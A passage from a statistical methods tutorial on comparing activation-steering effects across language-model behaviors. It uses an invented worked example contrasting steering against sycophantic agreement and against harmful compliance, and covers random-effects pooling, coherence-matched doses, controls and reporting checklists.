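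Pooling matters more for rare behaviors. Suppose a sixth behavior has a log odds ratio of 2.8 and a standard error of 0.67, like that of harmful compliance in the constructed example. Its raw estimate would rank first. If we keep the same average and $\tau^2$ for simplicity, its $B_i$ is only 0.54 and its pooled estimate is 2.11, which ranks second. If all the true effects were the same, $\tau^2$ would be near zero and pooling would bring nearly all the estimates to the average, removing most of the false ranking.

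The pooled estimates need their own intervals, which are sometimes too narrow. *Study specific prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (van Aert, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which these intervals contained the true effect much less often than they should have when the variation between studies was small but not negligible.

### Hand-picked behaviors

The random-effects model assumes that the trials are a random sample from a hypothetical population of trials, as *Numbers needed to treat derived from meta-analyses* explains. Steering researchers rarely choose behaviors at random. They pick behaviors that matter for safety, have existing datasets, or seem likely to respond to steering. Bigelow and colleagues chose their personas partly because they expected steering to work on them, so the average effect in their study is probably larger than the average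 for behaviors in general.

The choice of behaviors also affects the measured variation. Five closely related personality traits would probably give a small $\tau$, and adding behaviors such as double spacing and impersonating Marie Curie would probably raise it. A prediction interval from either set applies only to further behaviors chosen in the same way. Testing more behaviors makes the interval more precise but doesn't correct for how they were chosen. Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 replies per model to measure how steering affects 67 behaviors, and even that set represents only the kinds of behavior it includes. A researcher who wants to generalize could first write down a broad list of behaviors and then draw the test behaviors from it at random.

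A related weakness of partial pooling is that it treats the behaviors as interchangeable before the results are known. If there is good reason to expect steering to work less well for public figures than for personality traits, pulling both toward one average will make them look too similar. Giving each category its own average is better, if each contains enough behaviors to estimate one.

To compare two named behaviors, such as sycophancy and refusal, a researcher can calculate the gap between the two effects in each model and apply the random-effects model to the gaps, without treating the behaviors as a sample from a population. Suppose the effect on sycophancy exceeds the effect on refusal by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 in three models and falls short by 0.4 in a fourth, and each gap has a standard error of 0.3. The average gap is 0.3 and $\tau$ is about 0.41. The Hartung–Knapp interval for the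 average is −0.51 to 1.11, and the prediction interval for a fifth model is −1.79 to 2.39. Sycophancy responded more strongly in three of the four models, but the data don't establish that it does so on average or that it would in a fifth model.

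## A complete comparison of sycophancy and refusal, from data to verdict

This invented case, unlike the earlier one, has data that allow a clear ranking. A researcher has one vector that steers a model away from sycophantic agreement and another that steers it away from harmful compliance and toward refusal. The researcher wants to know which behavior steering reduces more. The order of the steps matters because several choices could decide the answer if the researcher made them after seeing the results.

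### The plan

The researcher first writes down the claim that, at strengths that reduce coherence equally, steering lowers the log-odds of sycophantic agreement more than the log-odds of harmful compliance in this model. The main result will therefore be the difference between two log odds ratios. The dose rule sets each vector to the strength at which 95% of free-text replies are coherent, down from 99% without steering.

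The main test has 400 two-option questions per behavior. In each question, one reply shows the behavior and the other does not. The replies that show the behavior are balanced across the answer letters, and the model's choice is the option with the higher probability. A smaller free-text test will check whether the result extends to replies the model writes itself.

The plan also has to specify how to score ambiguous free-text replies. In Aamir and Bin Adil's experiments, models sometimes withdrew a correct answer under pressure without committing to another one (Llama in 8.2% of cases, Qwen in 1.4%). Llama and Qwen gave in at nearly equal rates, 43.1% and 41.8%, if only switches to a wrong answer are counted, but Llama's rate is eight points higher if withdrawals are counted too.

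In *SteerCheck*, a method for auditing claims about steering, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) fixed their pass criteria and stopping rules before seeing the corresponding results, and kept every failed run. Similarly, after freezing the layer and coefficient, Raj never changed them in response to a bad result on new questions.

### Setting the two strengths

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) applies an equal-coherence rule by using a binary search to find coefficients whose average coherence is close to a target of 80 out of 100. It then interpolates the behavior score between the settings just above and just below the target. The interpolated score is for a strength that nobody ran, so our researcher instead runs the chosen strength on new prompts.

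That run should measure coherence again. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose steering strengths that kept average coherence at 75 or more on ten questions per trait. On ten new questions, their own steering method kept coherence above that limit for only one of three traits in Llama, two in Qwen and all three in Gemma.

Coherence on 200 new free-text prompts per behavior is 95% with the sycophancy vector and 94% with the refusal vector. The one-point gap could easily be due to chance, so the researcher keeps both steering strengths.

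### From counts to a ranking

| Behavior | Unsteered | Steered | Log odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 320 of 400 (80%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | −2.77 | −3.12 to −2.43 |
| Harmful compliance | 200 of 400 (50%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | −0.85 | −1.14 to −0.56 |

The comparison passes the interval test because the range for sycophantic agreement, 80% to 20%, contains the range for harmful compliance, 50% to 30%. Since the four rates are estimates, the researcher also checks that chance could not easily have produced this pattern. Sycophantic agreement was 30 points higher than harmful compliance before steering (interval 23.7 to 36.3) and 10 points lower after it (interval 4.0 to 16.0). Both intervals exclude zero, so the pattern is well supported. If steered sycophantic agreement had been 27% instead of 20%, the second gap would have been only 3 points, too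 small to rely on.

The log odds ratios differ by −1.93, with an interval of −2.38 to −1.47 if we treat the steered and unsteered answers as independent samples. But both sets of answers come from the same questions, so we can pair them. Suppose steering corrected 244 sycophantic answers and spoiled 4 good ones, and corrected 84 harmful answers and spoiled 4 good ones. A paired analysis then narrows the interval to −2.29 to −1.56.

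The ranking is the same on the other scales:

| Scale | Sycophantic agreement | Harmful compliance | Comparison (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | −60 | −20 | Difference −40 (−48.7 to −31.3) |
| Risk ratio | 0.25 | 0.60 | Ratio of the two 0.42 (0.32 to 0.55) |
| Probit | −1.68 | −0.52 | Difference −1.16 (−1.43 to −0.89) |

Containment already guarantees this agreement between the estimates. The intervals add that the gap is clear of chance on each scale.

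The comparison still assumes that the two rates share a scale. On the probit scale, the ranking would reverse only if the thresholds for harmful requests were more than 3.2 times as spread out as those for the sycophancy prompts. With two-option questions, the researcher can check this from the logits. The unsteered logit differences have a standard deviation of 2.6 for harmful requests and 2.1 for sycophancy, a ratio of only 1.2. The average logit difference falls by 3.5 for sycophancy and by 1.4 for harmful compliance, which gives the same ranking without pooling the prompts first.

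### Checking what the vectors changed

The averages could still include prompts on which steering moved the logit difference the wrong way. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy and measured an average improvement of 4.23 in the logit difference, but on at least seven of the 128 prompts it moved by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction. In our comparison, it moved the wrong way on 4% of sycophancy prompts and 12% of harmful requests. Most of these reversals were too small to change the model's choice.

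Twenty random vectors of the same length lower sycophantic agreement from 80% to 76% on average and leave harmful compliance at 50%. Random disturbance tends to push two-option answers toward 50%, so it could not plausibly lower sycophantic agreement to 20%.

A stricter control is to shuffle the labels of the example pairs and build a new vector from them. In Raj's tests, the real vector beat nearly all of 20 random vectors at 96% of the settings, but nearly all of 20 label-shuffled ones at only 72%. Shuffling can leave much of the original direction intact, so the real vector can lose to a shuffled one even if its effect is specific. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of their shuffled vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real one. The four that had a larger effect than the real vector all had cosines above 0.8.

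The vectors also have little effect on behaviors they are not meant to change. The model agrees with 87% of true statements, down from 90%, and helps with 97% of harmless requests, down from 98%.

Steering lowers sycophantic agreement from 74% to 18% in the free-text test and harmful compliance from 46% to 33%. Incoherent replies do not explain the ranking. Even if we count all the incoherent replies under the sycophancy vector as sycophantic, the steered rate is 23%, and the range from 74% to 23% still contains the range for harmful compliance.

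Before trusting these rates, the researcher should look for impossible counts. Aamir and Bin Adil's first results showed a small model answering every trivia question correctly. Their software had searched the judge's verdicts for "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT", so it counted wrong answers as correct.

### The sentence the data support

The researcher can now write:

> In this model, steering reduced sycophantic agreement more than harmful compliance, at strengths that left about 95% of free-text replies coherent. On two-option questions, sycophantic agreement fell from 80% to 20% and harmful compliance fell from 50% to 30%. The log odds ratios differed by −1.93 (95% interval −2.38 to −1.47), and the ranking was the same in free text.

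The shorter claim "Sycophancy is easier to steer than refusal" leaves out the model, the dose, the direction of steering and the prompts. The prompts can matter a great deal. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either politics or language-processing research and tested them on the other subject. In the nine cases where the vector clearly worked on its own subject, the median effect on the other subject was less than half as large.

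Medical reviewers have had similar trouble with wording. In *Informative statements to communicate the findings of systematic reviews of interventions*, Santesso, Glenton and colleagues give "possibly large but non-significant results" as an example of a confusing phrase, and note that authors sometimes report results without saying how certain those results are. A steering paper can avoid both problems by giving the difference with its interval.

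### If one fact were different

**The sycophancy effect disappears in free text.** Suppose free-text sycophantic agreement falls only from 74% to 72%, while harmful compliance still falls from 46% to 33%. The sycophancy vector then changes which prepared answer the model picks, with no detectable effect on what it writes. It would be tempting to reverse the ranking, but the free-text log odds ratios differ by 0.45 in favor of harmful compliance, with an interval of −0.15 to 1.05. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* recommends that claims about generated text rest on free-text tests evaluated separately from multiple-choice scores. By that standard, the claim shrinks to:

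> Steering changed the model's choice between prepared answers more for sycophancy than for harmful compliance. In free text, it did not detectably reduce sycophancy, and the data do not show which behavior changed more.

**Agreement with true statements falls just as far.** If it drops from 90% to 36%, its log odds ratio is −2.77, the same as for sycophantic agreement. The original numbers are still correct, but they describe a vector that makes the model disagree with users whether or not they are right. Buchan found that a model represented sycophantic and factual agreement differently, yet the steering vector overlapped equally with both. A failure of this kind may therefore come from how the researcher built the vector, and a better one might separate the two. Until someone tests one, the researcher can write:

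> Steering reduced agreement with users in general, including agreement with true statements, more than it reduced harmful compliance. The data do not show an effect specific to sycophancy.

Suppose harmful compliance starts at 3% and falls from 12 of 400 requests to 5, about the same shift in log-odds as before. The two ranges no longer overlap, so the comparison fails the interval test. Sycophancy still has the larger shift in log-odds, by 1.88 with an interval of 0.77 to 2.99. But the risk ratios are 0.25 for sycophancy and 0.42 for harmful compliance, and that difference could easily be due to chance. If two harmful replies had remained instead of five, harmful compliance would have had the larger proportional drop.

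The baseline itself is also fragile. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found in pilot runs that refusal rates varied by 3 to 4 points depending on how the prompts were phrased, which is as much as the whole base rate here. The researcher could test requests that the unsteered model accepts more often. With the present data, the sentence would be:

Steering reduced sycophantic agreement from 80% to 20%. Harmful compliance was already rare, at 3%, and it is unclear whether steering reduced it by a smaller proportion.

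**The researcher tuned the strength for sycophancy alone.** Suppose the researcher found the best strength for sycophancy and used it, relative to activation size, for the refusal vector too. Replies under the refusal vector are still 99% coherent, so there was room to steer harder. In *Persona Dosing*, the strength needed for an average score of 60 in Qwen was 0.61 for hallucination, 0.87 for sycophancy and 1.22 for "evil", all with the same steering module, so a strength tuned for one of these traits would be too weak or too strong for the others.

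At 95% coherence, harmful compliance might have fallen to 12%. The range from 50% to 12% does not fit inside the range from 80% to 20%. Sycophancy would keep its lead in log-odds (−2.77 against −1.99), but the risk ratios would be almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.24. Without that extra test, the paper should say:

> At the strength chosen for sycophancy, steering reduced sycophantic agreement more than harmful compliance. Stronger steering might have reduced harmful compliance further.

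**The two scores come from different rubrics.** Suppose 80, 20, 50 and 30 are average grades out of 100 instead of rates. The interval test no longer applies, because the rubrics may not share a scale, and the log-odds of an average grade have no clear meaning.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, the judges' scores correlated with human scores at 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.88 for refusal. This is good evidence that the judges applied each rubric much as people would, but it doesn't make a point of sycophancy equal to a point of refusal. Even on the same rubric, one judge used all 11 possible scores while another mostly gave the few that the rubric described.

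Asking a judge which of two replies is better avoids numeric grades. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) did this and ranked the steering strengths for each trait much as the grades had. This confirms the order within a trait, but it cannot put two traits on one scale. The researcher could regrade the replies as yes or no and repeat the interval test. The existing grades support only this:

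Steering lowered the average sycophancy grade from 80 to 20 and the average harmful compliance grade from 50 to 30. The two rubrics differ, so we can't tell from these grades which effect is larger.

### What to report

Medicine has a standard checklist for reporting randomized trials, CONSORT (2025). It calls for the number of participants analyzed, the result in each group, and the effect with its precision. For yes-or-no outcomes, it calls for both an absolute and a relative effect. AI evaluation is less settled. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". According to Executive Gov, the agency's draft guidance recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalizing beyond what a benchmark covers.

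Steering papers should also report how many replies they excluded. Raj dropped 12 of 288 matched sets of replies because at least one reply in each never ended. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, and seven involved steering away from refusal, so the exclusions were spread unevenly across the comparison.

| Report | In this example | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and exclusions | 320 and 80 of 400; 200 and 120 of 400; none excluded | The precision is unknown, and exclusions may have changed the rates |
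| Base rates | 80% and 50% | The steered scores do not show how far either behavior moved |
| Dose rule | 95% coherent replies, set on separate prompts | One behavior may have received a harder push |
| Coherence on new prompts | 95% and 94% | Part of the reduction may be gibberish |
| Effect on two scales | −60 and −20 points; log odds ratios −2.77 and −0.85 | The ranking may depend on the scale |
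| Interval for the difference | −2.38 to −1.47 in log-odds | The gap may be chance, even if only one effect is significant |
| Share of anti-steerable prompts | 4% and 12% | The average may hide prompts on which steering backfired |
| Controls | Random vectors, true statements, harmless requests, free text | The effect may come from general disturbance, general disagreement or refusal, or the answer format |
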